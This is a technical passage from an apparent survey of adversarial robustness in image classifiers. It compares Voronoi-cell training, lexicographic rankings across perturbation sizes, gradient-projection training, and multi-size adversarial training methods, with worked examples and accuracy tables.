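Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) used Voronoi cells for training in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, before Kim and Malde proposed them for testing. They replaced the ball of radius ε in adversarial training with the Voronoi cell of each training image, which removes the need to choose ε. The adversary gets more room around images that are far from other classes than around images that are close to them. The attack takes gradient steps and stops before it would get closer to an image of another class than to the original image. It checks only the ten nearest training images from each of the other classes, and ignores images of the same class.

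Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also gave a theoretical reason to prefer cells to balls. Suppose two classes lie on flat parallel sheets 2 units apart, and a classifier must be correct on every input within 0.5 of either sheet. The hardest inputs are 0.5 from their own sheet, on the side facing the other one.

If training guarantees the correct label only within a ball of radius 1 around each training example, an input 0.5 away from the sheet must be within 1 of an example. By Pythagoras, that example can be at most √(1² − 0.5²) = 0.87 away along the sheet. A 1-NN classifier only needs an example of the correct class to be closer to the input than any example of the other class, which could be as close as 1.5. The nearest correct example can then be up to √(1.5² − 0.5²) = 1.41 away along the sheet. Examples can therefore be spaced 1.63 times as far apart in every direction with 1-NN, so on a ten-dimensional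 sheet the ball method needs about 1.63¹⁰, or 135, times as many examples. In general, the ratio grows at least as fast as 2^(k/2), where k is the dimension of the sheet.

The argument assumes that a network could output anything outside the balls it trained on. Real networks usually generalise beyond these balls to some extent, so cells could have a much smaller advantage in practice.

On CIFAR-10, training with cells and ordinary adversarial training produced the same average robust accuracy over the tested range, 29%. The network trained with cells was less accurate on clean images but more accurate under larger perturbations. On MNIST, the two networks were almost equally accurate up to size 0.3, the size used to train the ordinary network. At 0.4, the network trained with cells had 76.3% accuracy and the ordinary network had 2.6%. Retraining the ordinary network at 0.4 raised its average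 robust accuracy from 67% to 76%, still below the 81% of the network trained with cells. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used only the fast gradient sign method and BIM as attacks, so stronger attacks might lower all of these figures.

The MNIST score of 76.3% at size 0.4 is also less desirable than it appears. Tramèr and colleagues changed the class of 88% of digits by hand using perturbations of that size, so a network that agreed with people would score about 12%. The cells allow such large perturbations because MNIST training images of different classes are at least 0.737 apart under ℓ∞, even though much smaller changes can turn one digit into another.

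## Ranking that puts smaller perturbations first

One classifier may do better at small perturbation sizes and another at large ones. Voronoi cells determine which perturbed inputs count, but not which of these classifiers is better. A lexicographic order ranks higher the classifier that does better at the smallest size where the two differ, just as a dictionary orders two words by the first letter where they differ.

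### Lexicographical Genuine Robustness

*Finding a human-like classifier*, an anonymous conference submission from 2019, proposed this order under the name Lexicographical Genuine Robustness. Its abstract makes three arguments:

- Researchers should consider perturbations of varying sizes, not only one fixed threshold.
- They need a different way of generating perturbed inputs, both to train robust classifiers and to measure them.
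- They should give accuracy at some sizes priority over accuracy at others.

The abstract also names the Optimal Lexicographically Genuinely Robust Classifier as a candidate for the ideal classifier. It prioritizes accuracy on meaningful perturbed examples with smaller perturbations. To train a neural network to approximate it, the submission uses a method from *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) for teaching a network new tasks without making it forget old ones.

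Later work supports the first two arguments. Rankings change with perturbation size, and ordinary robust accuracy counts real examples of one class as attacks on another. The argument for putting smaller perturbations first is harder to assess. They are less likely to change an input's true class, which is a good reason to give them more weight. But weights that shrink as ε grows would also do this, without letting the smallest size overrule all the others.

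### The order on a grid of sizes

This order compares classifiers by their accuracy at chosen perturbation sizes ε₁ < ε₂ < … < εₘ. Classifier A ranks above classifier B if A is more accurate at the smallest size where their accuracies differ. The order ranks any two classifiers unless they tie at every size. It also agrees with dominance, because if A's accuracy is never lower than B's, it must be higher at the first size where they differ.

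The three one-dimensional classifiers with equal areas make a simple test. Recall that f₃ has its boundary halfway between the classes, f₂ adds a needless second boundary at −4, and f₁ has its boundary at the very edge of the positive class. Their genuine adversarial accuracies, which count each input only for its nearest data point, are:

| Classifier | Size 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
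| f₃ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| f₂ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 87.5% |
| f₁ | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 93.8% |

The lexicographic order is f₃, f₂, f₁. All three tie at size 0, f₁ falls behind the other two at 0.5, and f₂ falls behind f₃ at 2.5. A plain average over the same sizes would rank f₁ ahead of f₂, even though the slightest change to an input at the edge of the positive class can make f₁ misclassify it.

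Putting smaller perturbations first can still produce a bad ranking if the underlying measure is flawed. Kim and Malde also tried perturbations of exactly size ε without excluding inputs that are closer to other data points. By that measure, f₂ and f₃ score the same up to size 5, and then f₂ scores higher. At size 6, an adversary can push positive inputs below −4, where f₂ again classifies them as positive. The lexicographic order would therefore rank f₂ above f₃ because of f₂'s needless boundary.

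For the five CIFAR-10 networks that Risse and colleagues tested, the result depends on where the grid starts:

| Smallest size | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | Adversarial, margin + adversarial, certified, universal margin, ordinary |
| 4/255 | Certified, margin + adversarial, adversarial, universal margin, ordinary |
| 8/255 | Certified, margin + adversarial, universal margin, adversarial, ordinary |

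No two networks tie at any of these sizes, so the smallest size in each grid determines the ranking. A grid that starts at 1/255 gives the same ranking as robust accuracy at 1/255, and the measurements at 4/255 and 8/255 do not affect it.

Starting at size zero would rank classifiers by clean accuracy. Risse and colleagues' table begins at 1/255, so it omits clean accuracy, but ordinary training usually gives the highest. If that holds for these five networks, ordinary training would move from last place to first, even though its robust accuracy at 4/255 is 1%. On RobustBench, nearly all the robust models would likewise rank below their ordinary counterparts, regardless of their robust accuracy.

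### Comparing the most fragile inputs first

A grid isn't strictly necessary. On a finite test set, applying the order to all sizes amounts to comparing minimum distances, starting with the smallest. Suppose each classifier's distances are sorted in ascending order and the two lists first differ at position k, where A has the larger distance. The two curves are identical below B's k-th distance. At that distance, B has lost at least k inputs and A only k − 1, so A has the higher robust accuracy at the first size where the curves differ.

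Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, study this order on lists of numbers in general. Their opening example has three lists, which can stand for the minimum distances of three classifiers on the same three images:

| Classifier | Distances | In ascending order | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 2, 4 | 2, 4, 5 | 3.67 |
| B | 2, 6, 3 | 2, 3, 6 | 3.67 |
| C | 8, 7, 1 | 1, 7, 8 | 5.33 |

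A ranks first because it ties with B on the smallest distance and beats it on the next smallest. C ranks last because of a single image, although it has by far the largest mean. Ranking by area under the curve would put C first and leave A and B tied.

The equivalence can fail for a continuous distribution of inputs, because two curves might cross infinitely often as ε approaches zero, leaving no smallest difference. A grid avoids this problem.

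Other fields use the same order when there is a reason to give the smallest value priority. Network engineers have used it to share bandwidth so that no user can gain except at the expense of someone who has less. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues) applies it to demographic groups, first minimising the highest group error, then the next highest, and so on. *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra) uses it to evaluate search and recommendation systems. There are moral reasons to give priority to the worst-off group of people, but it's much less clear why the least robust photograph in a test set of 10,000 should have priority over the rest.

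### A limit of exponential weights

The lexicographic order is also an extreme case of a weighted area. Give robust accuracy at size ε the weight e^(−λε), where a larger λ favours smaller sizes more strongly. If D is the minimum distance of a random input, then

∫ e^(−λε) ρ(ε) dε = (1 − the mean of e^(−λD)) / λ.

The classifier with the largest weighted area is therefore the one with the smallest sum of e^(−λD) over the test inputs. Abernethy and colleagues call this sum the exponential loss. When λ is large, the smallest distances supply nearly all of it, so the ranking approaches the lexicographic one. For the three classifiers above:

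| λ | Sum for A | Sum for B | Sum for C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.096 | 2.108 | 1.851 | C, A, B |
| 0.45 | 0.677 | 0.733 | 0.708 | A, C, B |
| 0.5 | 0.585 | 0.641 | 0.655 | A, B, C |

For a larger test set, λ may have to be very large. If g is the first nonzero difference between two classifiers' sorted distances, any λ above ln(n)/g guarantees the lexicographic result on n inputs. With 10,000 images and a difference of 0.001, this bound is about 9,200. At that λ, the weight halves each time ε grows by 0.000075, about a fiftieth of one step in an 8-bit image. Few people who say that small perturbations matter more can want the weight to fall that quickly.

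Choosing the best classifier from an infinite set is harder than comparing two. Abernethy and colleagues found that exponential weights can be very slow to approach the lexicographic answer when the set is infinite. They proved that the two smallest values get within about ln(n)/λ of their ideal levels on any set, but the third and later values have no such guarantee, even when the set is a single straight line.

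Suppose the available lists of distances lie on the line between (0.001, 0.001, 1) and (0, 0.667, 0.667). The lexicographic order ranks the first endpoint highest because its smallest value is 0.001 rather than 0. At λ = 10, the exponential loss is smallest near (0.00007, 0.62, 0.69), close to the second endpoint. At λ = 100, it is smallest near (0.0009, 0.066, 0.97), much closer to the lexicographic choice. For the best point at λ = 100 to be as far from the lexicographic choice as it was at λ = 10, the first endpoint's advantage of 0.001 would have to shrink to about 10⁻²⁷.

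So convergence is slow mostly because the lexicographic order acts on tiny advantages. In this example, a 0.001 advantage on one image outweighs a 0.666 disadvantage on another. The exponential loss with a moderate λ gives the opposite ranking, which most users would prefer.

The guarantee for the two smallest values is also of little use for real classifiers. If two networks each mislabel at least two test images, the two smallest minimum distances are zero for both. A network with 99% accuracy on 10,000 test images has a hundred zeros before its first positive distance.

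### Tiny leads, single images and tolerances

The most serious objection to the order is that a negligible lead at a small perturbation size can outweigh any difference at larger ones. A classifier that labels 9,001 clean images correctly but misclassifies all of them under perturbations of size 1/255 ranks above one that labels 9,000 correctly and still classifies all of those correctly at 8/255.

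Such leads are often due to chance. Suppose two classifiers are equally accurate in the long run, and exactly one of them is right on about 500 of 10,000 test images. Chance alone will typically give one of them a lead of around 20 images (√500 is about 22), and they will tie exactly only about one time in fifty. A lexicographic ranking that starts at perturbation size zero therefore nearly always ranks classifiers by clean accuracy, and the resulting order is often due to chance.

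If two classifiers have the same clean accuracy, the order over all sizes favors the one with the larger smallest positive distance, so a single fragile image decides the ranking. Researchers usually know that distance only from an attack, which gives an upper bound, so one more random restart on one image could reverse the result. A mean distance over thousands of images is far less sensitive to a change in one image's measured distance.

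A natural remedy is to treat small differences as ties, but this can make the ranking circular. Suppose leads of less than one percentage point count as ties in the following comparison:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90.0% | 50% |
| B | 90.8% | 45% |
| C | 91.6% | 40% |

A ranks above B because they tie on clean accuracy and A has higher robust accuracy. B ranks above C for the same reason. But C is 1.6 points more accurate than A on clean images, so C ranks above A, and none of the three is best.

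Rounding clean accuracy down to whole points would remove the circle and rank C first, then A, then B. But accuracies of 90.0% and 90.9% would then tie, while 90.9% and 91.0% would not. Another rule keeps every classifier within one point of the best clean accuracy and chooses the most robust of those. With all three available, B wins, because A is more than one point behind C. If C is withdrawn, A comes within a point of the best and wins instead, so the choice between A and B depends on whether C is included, even though C would not win.

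Abernethy and colleagues show that a tolerance used during optimisation can also cause an error that doesn't shrink with the tolerance. The usual method finds the best smallest value, then the best second-smallest value without lowering the first, and so on. When every step is exact, the method finds the lexicographic best. But they describe a curved three-dimensional set where the best third value is 1 and the method can stop at 0.75 if it allows any error at all. They prove that this can't happen in flat-sided convex sets (polytopes), but there is no particular reason to expect the distances that neural networks can achieve to form such a set.

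A fixed minimum avoids the circular rankings and keeps the order of two classifiers from depending on whether a third is available. If users require a clean accuracy of at least 90.5% and then rank by robust accuracy, B beats C with or without A. Choosing the threshold still takes judgement, but users can base it on the consequences of errors. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* similarly uses lexicographic objectives to limit how much performance agents acting on noisy observations give up for robustness.

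### When priority costs nothing

Defenders of this order can reply that clean accuracy and robustness need not conflict. Under genuine adversarial accuracy, each input counts for only one data point, and the 1-NN classifier scores 100% at every perturbation size on the data it was built from. A classifier that is best at size zero can therefore also be best at every other size, so putting small sizes first does not require giving up robustness at larger ones.

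This answers the worry about large sacrifices but makes the lexicographic order unnecessary for finding the ideal classifier. If one classifier scores 100% at every size, it comes first under any weighting. The order affects only the ranking of imperfect classifiers, which are the ones the objections apply to.

The 1-NN guarantee does not apply to new data, on which every practical classifier is imperfect. Kim and Malde acknowledge that getting the best result on such data would require a training method that makes a network behave like a 1-NN classifier built from test images the network has never seen. Until someone finds such a method, researchers will still have to choose between networks that are most robust at different perturbation sizes.

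When classes overlap, the conflict returns even with unlimited data. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes of unequal size, a lexicographic order that starts at perturbation size zero selects the boundary with the lowest clean error, although a different boundary does better at perturbation size 1. Genuine adversarial accuracy doesn't resolve this case, because it assumes that every input has one correct label.

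### Training with gradient projection

Ordinary adversarial training often combines clean and adversarial losses in a weighted sum. Kim and Malde describe the usual version, which gives each loss a weight of one half. A weighted sum can decrease even when the clean loss rises, as long as the adversarial loss falls by enough, and lexicographic training has to prevent that trade-off.

Gradient Episodic Memory offers a way to train a classifier lexicographically. It was designed for continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another. The method stores some examples from each earlier task. Before each update, it checks whether the update would increase the loss on any of the stored sets. If so, it replaces the update with the closest one that, judging by the gradients, would not. Smaller perturbation sizes can take the place of the earlier tasks.

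With one smaller and one larger size, the calculation is short. Let g₀ be the gradient of the loss at the smaller size and g the gradient at the larger one. A training step subtracts a small multiple of g from the weights. If g · g₀ is zero or positive, the step doesn't raise the smaller-size loss, to a first approximation, and needs no change. If g · g₀ is negative, the method uses

g̃ = g − (g · g₀ / g₀ · g₀) g₀,

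which removes the part of g that would do harm.

For a network with just two weights, let g₀ = (2, 1) and g = (−2, 1). Then g · g₀ = −3 and g₀ · g₀ = 5, so g̃ = (−2, 1) + 0.6 × (2, 1) = (−0.8, 1.6). With a step of 0.1, the approximate changes in the two losses are:

| Direction subtracted | Smaller-size loss | Larger-size loss |
|---|---|---|
| g alone: (−2, 1) | +0.30 | −0.50 |
| Projected: (−0.8, 1.6) | 0 | −0.32 |
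| Weighted sum, 20% smaller and 80% larger: (−1.2, 1) | +0.14 | −0.34 |
| Weighted sum, half each: (0, 1) | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The projected step makes most of the progress at the larger size without raising the loss at the smaller one. It is itself a weighted sum, with 0.6 parts of g₀ to one part of g, but the method recalculates the weights at every step. With more than two sizes, the method must solve a small quadratic programming problem with one constraint for each smaller size.

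The method can fall short even for a network with a single weight w. Suppose the smaller-size loss is w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0, and the larger-size loss is (w − 1)²/2, which is lowest at w = 1. The lexicographic method gives w = 0, while minimizing an equally weighted sum of the two losses gives w = 0.5.

- Starting from w = 0, the smaller-size gradient is zero, so no conflict appears and a step of 0.1 moves w to 0.1. The gradients then point in opposite directions, the projection cancels every further update, and w stays at 0.1.
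- Starting from w = 0.7, the gradients conflict immediately and w stays at 0.7.

The projection protects the network's existing performance at the smaller size, but it doesn't find the best possible performance there. To do that, a trainer would have to finish minimising the loss at each size before moving on to the next. Even then, accuracy at a protected size can fall, because the method only protects the loss. Each update also needs perturbed examples at every protected size, so it takes more computation than training at a single size.

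### Adversarial training at very small sizes

In theory, ordinary adversarial training also puts accuracy first when ε is close to zero. For two classes, the robust error splits into two parts:

robust error at ε = clean error + ε × Per_ε.

Here ε × Per_ε is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. As ε shrinks, Per_ε approaches a weighted perimeter, the length of the boundary with extra weight where inputs are common. This perimeter is the initial slope of the robust error curve. When ε is tiny, even a large reduction in perimeter can't make up for a noticeable increase in clean error, so the perimeter matters only among classifiers with almost the same clean error.

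Bungert and Stinson (2022) made this precise in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*. They took classifiers with the lowest robust error at each perturbation size ε and let ε shrink to zero. Under some conditions on the data, any limit of these classifiers has the lowest possible clean error and, among all classifiers with that clean error, the smallest weighted perimeter. The limits are therefore chosen lexicographically, by accuracy first and robustness second.

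A one-dimensional example shows what the perimeter adds. Suppose inputs between 0 and 1 are always negative, those between 2 and 3 are always positive, and those between 1 and 2 are labelled by a coin flip. The middle interval contains 30% of inputs, with a density of 0.4 per unit of length in its left half and 0.2 in its right half. No classifier can have a clean error below 15%.

| Boundaries | Clean error | Robust error at ε = 0.01 |
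|---|---|---|
| One, at 1.75 | 15% | 15.2% |
| One, at 1.25 | 15% | 15.4% |
| Three, at 1.1, 1.25 and 1.4 | 15% | 16.2% |

Clean accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these three classifiers. Ranking them by perimeter puts first the one with a single boundary where inputs are rare. That classifier is also the most robust to small perturbations.

When only one classifier has the lowest clean error, the perimeter isn't needed to break a tie. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, proved that the best robust classifiers then approach that classifier everywhere within any bounded region as the perturbation size shrinks to zero. Earlier results showed only that the total volume where the two disagree shrinks to zero, which could still leave a thin spike of disagreement reaching far from the boundary.

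Morris and Murray also showed that the greatest distance between the two classifiers shrinks at least as fast as a constant times ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of features. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 features, that expression is 0.999 at an ε of 8/255, so the bound is too weak to be useful for images. Morris and Murray expected the true rate to be proportional to ε, and they proved this for smooth boundaries in a 2026 paper with Stinson.

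These results hold in the limit as ε goes to zero, and they don't make adversarial training at 8/255 lexicographic. At a fixed ε, the objective accepts an extra percentage point of clean error whenever that removes more than one percentage point of correctly labelled inputs from the vulnerable zone near the boundary. Bungert and Stinson also assume that inputs occur throughout the region they study, with no gaps between classes. Photographs of different classes do seem to have such gaps, and the boundary's position within a gap strongly affects robustness to larger perturbations but has no effect on the slope at zero.

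### Whether small-perturbation robustness makes a classifier human-like

The 2019 submission presents its ideal classifier as a step towards human-like robustness. People ignore tiny changes to a picture, so a human-like classifier should too. But a classifier that ignores tiny changes could still categorize pictures quite differently from people.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four of the more robust ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ size of 4/255. For each pair of classifiers, they searched the outputs of an image generator for pictures that the two confidently put in different categories, such as "lion" and "race car". For each of the 1,008 pictures, ten of sixty participants then chose between the same two categories.

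| Classifiers | Pictures | Agreement with a person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The four, each on pictures made to expose it | 504 per classifier | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The four, each on pictures made for other pairs | 504 per classifier | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust models from RobustBench | All 1,008 | 67.3% on average |
| Other people | All 1,008 | 81.3% on average |

The figures in the first row are near chance, but the average across the four classifiers had to be 50%, because each picture set two of them against each other and every human answer agreed with exactly one. A single classifier could still have agreed with people consistently. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a model with human-like category judgements would have scored about 86%, and none came close. Even on pictures that all ten people put in the same category, the four classifiers scored between 45.3% and 54.5%.

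The 17 other models provide better evidence of a general gap, because Reznik and colleagues didn't use them to make the pictures. These models agreed with individual people 14 points less often than people agreed with one another. The more robust of these models did not agree with people significantly more often, although a moderate relationship could easily go undetected with only 17 models. All the pictures came from a search for disagreement between robust classifiers, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

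Robust training makes networks more human-like in some respects. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier experiments on small images in which people tended to agree with a robust network when it and an ordinary one disagreed. They attribute the remaining gap between networks and people to the fact that adversarial training controls a network's outputs only near its training images, while their generated pictures lie well outside that range.

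This study included no classifier trained lexicographically, so the results don't directly refute the 2019 proposal. Reznik and colleagues' explanation also wouldn't apply to a classifier that is optimal under genuine adversarial accuracy, since the measure assigns a correct label to almost every possible input. But that label comes from the nearest data point, and the data point closest to a photograph in pixel values often shows something else.

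Part of the difficulty is deciding which perturbations count as small. In *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, Kamberov (2025) measured closeness with a perceptual metric instead of a norm, and found that the vast majority of classifiers are vulnerable to inputs that are close by this metric. These inputs differ in kind from the usual adversarial examples. A ranking that puts small ℓ∞ perturbations first may therefore prioritize changes that people wouldn't single out as small.

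Robustness to small perturbations may also fail to carry over to larger ones. In *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition*, Orhan and Lake (2019) gave image classifiers an explicit memory of past examples, inspired by human vision. The memory helped against some small adversarial perturbations but not against more natural changes, which are typically larger. Features that relied more on the overall shape of objects helped with natural changes. A lexicographic ranking would count the memory's gains at small sizes, but it would count the shape-based features' gains on larger changes only if the classifiers tied at every smaller size.

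## Training for robustness over a range of sizes

Ordinary adversarial training uses one perturbation size, so it directly rewards robust accuracy only at that size. It often has a large effect on accuracy at other sizes too, but as a by-product. Researchers have tried to control accuracy across the whole range by varying the perturbation size during training, giving each image its own size, or changing the labels. Each of these choices favours a particular rule for ranking classifiers, even when researchers don't state one.

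### How the training size shapes the curve

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 five times, each time at a different ℓ∞ size. They then attacked every version at all five sizes with 20 steps of PGD. The best result at each test size is in bold:

| Training size | Tested at 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
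|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | **95.1%** | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | **86.8%** | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | **79.3%** | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | **65.7%** | **43.1%** |

At four of the five sizes, the network trained at that size does best, and at 4/255 it trails the best network by only 0.2 points. The training size therefore determines where the curve is high, much like the noise level in randomised smoothing. Every pair of curves crosses, so none of these networks dominates another. A lexicographic order starting at size zero ranks them by increasing training size, which is the reverse of their order at 8/255.

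Even the ranking by average depends on how the average is computed. The plain mean of the five columns puts the 4/255 network first, with 70.6% against 69.8% for the 8/255 network. But three of the five test sizes are 2/255 or smaller, so the plain mean gives small sizes extra weight. Joining the measured values with straight lines and averaging over the whole range puts the 8/255 network first, with 64.9% against 64.5%.

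Matching the training size to the test size isn't always best. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested networks at 8/255 and found that training at a slightly larger size, such as 8.8/255, could marginally improve their robust accuracy. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, found a clearer case with a small network on Fashion-MNIST:

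| Training size | Tested at 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Training at 0.2 gives better results than training at 0.1 at both perturbation sizes, 0.1 and 0.2, but lowers clean accuracy by 1.6 points. The network trained at 0.1 loses 13 points of accuracy between sizes 0 and 0.1, then 65 between 0.1 and 0.2. This is consistent with the kink that Risse and colleagues saw near the perturbation size used in training on the same dataset, although measurements at three sizes can't show exactly where the curve bends. Durgule tested only one dataset and one architecture. On CIFAR-10, doubling the perturbation size used in training from 4/255 to 8/255 made almost no difference to results at 4/255.

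Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, went up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10. They compared their own training method, also called SORA, with three earlier ones. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD at the training size:

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORA | 87.9%, 66.9% | 79.9%, 48.6% | 72.2%, 37.3% | 67.7%, 27.1% |
| N-FGSM | 87.4%, 66.4% | 79.1%, 48.7% | 69.4%, 37.5% | 61.2%, 29.2% |
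| MultiGrad | 87.6%, 66.5% | 80.6%, 43.3% | 73.5%, 36.7% | 74.9%, 0% |
| ATAS | 90.6%, 61.5% | 87.3%, 41.9% | 86.9%, 12.1% | 83.9%, 8.9% |

SORA's clean accuracy falls by 20 points across its row. The robust accuracies in a row can't be compared with each other because each was measured at a different test size, so the table can't show whether training at 16/255 improves robust accuracy at that size.

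In a second experiment by Teymourian and colleagues, a network trained with SORA at 8/255 has 28.5% accuracy at 13/255 and 14.2% at 17/255. Linear interpolation gives about 18% at 16/255, where the network trained at 16/255 has 27.1%. Doubling the training size therefore seems to raise accuracy at 16/255 by about nine points, and it lowers clean accuracy by twelve points.

### Catastrophic overfitting

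MultiGrad's drop to 0% at 16/255 is an example of catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness that mostly affects fast training methods. Training with a ten-step PGD attack takes 11 forward and 11 backward passes for each batch of images. The four methods in the table use a single-step attack, which takes two of each. In some single-step runs, accuracy under PGD collapses to nearly zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data), often within one, while accuracy under the one-step attack rises.

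Teymourian and colleagues show what the result looks like across sizes. They trained one network at 8/255 with the plain fast gradient sign method and another with SORA:

| Training, test attack | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 38.2% | 91.3% | 58.1% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| Fast gradient sign, PGD | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
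| SORA, one step | 69.4% | 64.0% | 51.8% | 40.4% | 32.9% |
| SORA, PGD | 69.0% | 62.7% | 44.0% | 28.5% | 14.2% |

Accuracy in the first row rises from 38% to 91%, but true robust accuracy can never rise as ε grows. Because the one-step attack always uses the full ε, the network sees perturbed training images only at that distance. It can learn to label those images correctly while the loss stays high at shorter distances, where PGD finds it. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting. Once the loss has a peak close to the original image, the one-step attack overshoots it and may return images that are easier to classify than the originals. Training on those images distorts the loss further.

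SORA shortens the step when the loss is strongly curved. Let g be the gradient of the loss before a step, p the sign of each of its entries, and g′ the gradient after the step. The ratio v = p·g′/‖g‖₁ is the share of the initial slope that remains at the end. SORA keeps a running average of v and sets the next maximum step to

α = 0.02/(1 − v), but never more than 2ε.

α is 0.04, or about 10/255, if half the slope remains, and about 5/255 if none does. SORA then moves each pixel value by a random amount between zero and α, so the network trains on perturbations of many sizes. Training already computes nearly everything needed for both gradients, so the extra computation is negligible.

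On CIFAR-10, the maximum step almost always stayed at its cap, so the curvature rule had little effect, and N-FGSM, which relies on large random noise, was about as robust as SORA. The difference was much larger on PathMNIST, a set of small images of human tissue. There, SORA kept 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and N-FGSM kept 1.9%. That comparison favours SORA, because Teymourian and colleagues chose two of SORA's settings using PathMNIST but ran N-FGSM with its published defaults. With better settings, N-FGSM reached 37.1% under PGD, against 45.6% for SORA. SORA still trains for one perturbation size, so it suits a ranking at a fixed ε. Training at that size takes less computation with SORA and is less likely to fail.

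### Mixing sizes during training

To cover several sizes at once, a trainer can draw a new ε for each batch or image from some distribution P. The objective becomes

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) and over ε drawn from P of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ].

If L were 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the mixed loss would be the area under the robust error curve, weighted by P. Mixing therefore suits the area rule, though the usual loss only approximates this count of mistakes. Mixing also lets improvement at one size offset worse performance at another, which Gradient Episodic Memory is designed to prevent.

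Hou and Liu compared a uniform mix with the threat conditional network (TCN), a more elaborate design that takes ε as an extra input. A small added network turns ε into a scale and a shift for each channel of the main network's internal features, so the same weights can behave differently at different values of ε. The addition increases the number of parameters by 4.6%. During training, the ε input always matches the size of the attack.

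| CIFAR-10 network | Tested at 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| Uniform mix | 87.6% | 83.8% | 78.6% | 67.0% | 39.2% |
| TCN, setting matched to each test | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |
| TCN, setting fixed at 0 | 93.9% | 86.6% | 74.5% | 44.9% | 11.7% |
| TCN, setting fixed at 8/255 | 87.4% | 83.7% | 79.6% | 69.8% | 45.2% |

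The uniform mix beats training at 8/255 for every perturbation size except 8/255. Its average over the whole range is 65.6%, less than a point higher.

Hou and Liu's main result is the row with matched settings, which isn't the robustness curve of any single classifier. A defender could get those figures only by knowing the size of the attack before classifying the image. A defender who chose the setting for clean images and then faced an attack at 8/255 would get 11.7%. Hou and Liu acknowledge that the network needs the size as an input, and leave unknown sizes to future work.

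The last row does describe a single classifier, and it is the more impressive result. This TCN dominates the network trained at 8/255 over the measured sizes, by two to four points. It leads even at 5/255, 6/255 and 7/255, which Hou and Liu left out of training, scoring 64.0%, 57.6% and 51.4% against the other network's 60.1%, 54.5% and 48.7%. Oddly, the TCN does better on perturbations of size 4/255 when its setting is 8/255 than when it is 4/255.

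Two things weaken the case for the TCN. The network it beats seems poorly trained, since a similar 18-layer network that Teymourian and colleagues trained with ten-step PGD kept 45.9% accuracy at a larger perturbation size, 9/255. The result also doesn't hold on every dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, a larger TCN with the correct setting scored 21.8% at 8/255, while the same architecture with ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 scored 39.6%.

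Combining separately trained networks is not an easy substitute. Hou and Liu's ensemble baseline used five times as many parameters as one network and scored 94.5% on clean images but only 20.1% at a perturbation size of 8/255.

### Raising the size gradually

Adversarial training from random weights can fail completely at large perturbation sizes, even with a multi-step attack. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD at 24/255 and got a clean accuracy of 10.9%, barely better than always predicting the same class. When they raised the size linearly from zero to 24/255 over the first 50 epochs, clean accuracy was 58.4%, and robust accuracy was 41.1% at 8/255 and 9.7% at 24/255. The gradual increase made little difference for final sizes of 8/255 and 16/255.

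Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found a quicker way. They took a network already trained at a smaller size and continued for just five epochs at the larger one. On CIFAR-10, they measured these accuracies under a 200-step PGD attack:

| Training size | Tested at 0 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
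| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

To explain why the starting weights matter, Shaeiri and colleagues measured the adversarial loss along a straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. For small ε, the loss along this line was convex, so gradient descent could follow it downhill, but for large ε and random initial weights it was not convex. Starting from an adversarially trained network made the loss nearly convex for large ε, but starting from an ordinary network didn't help.

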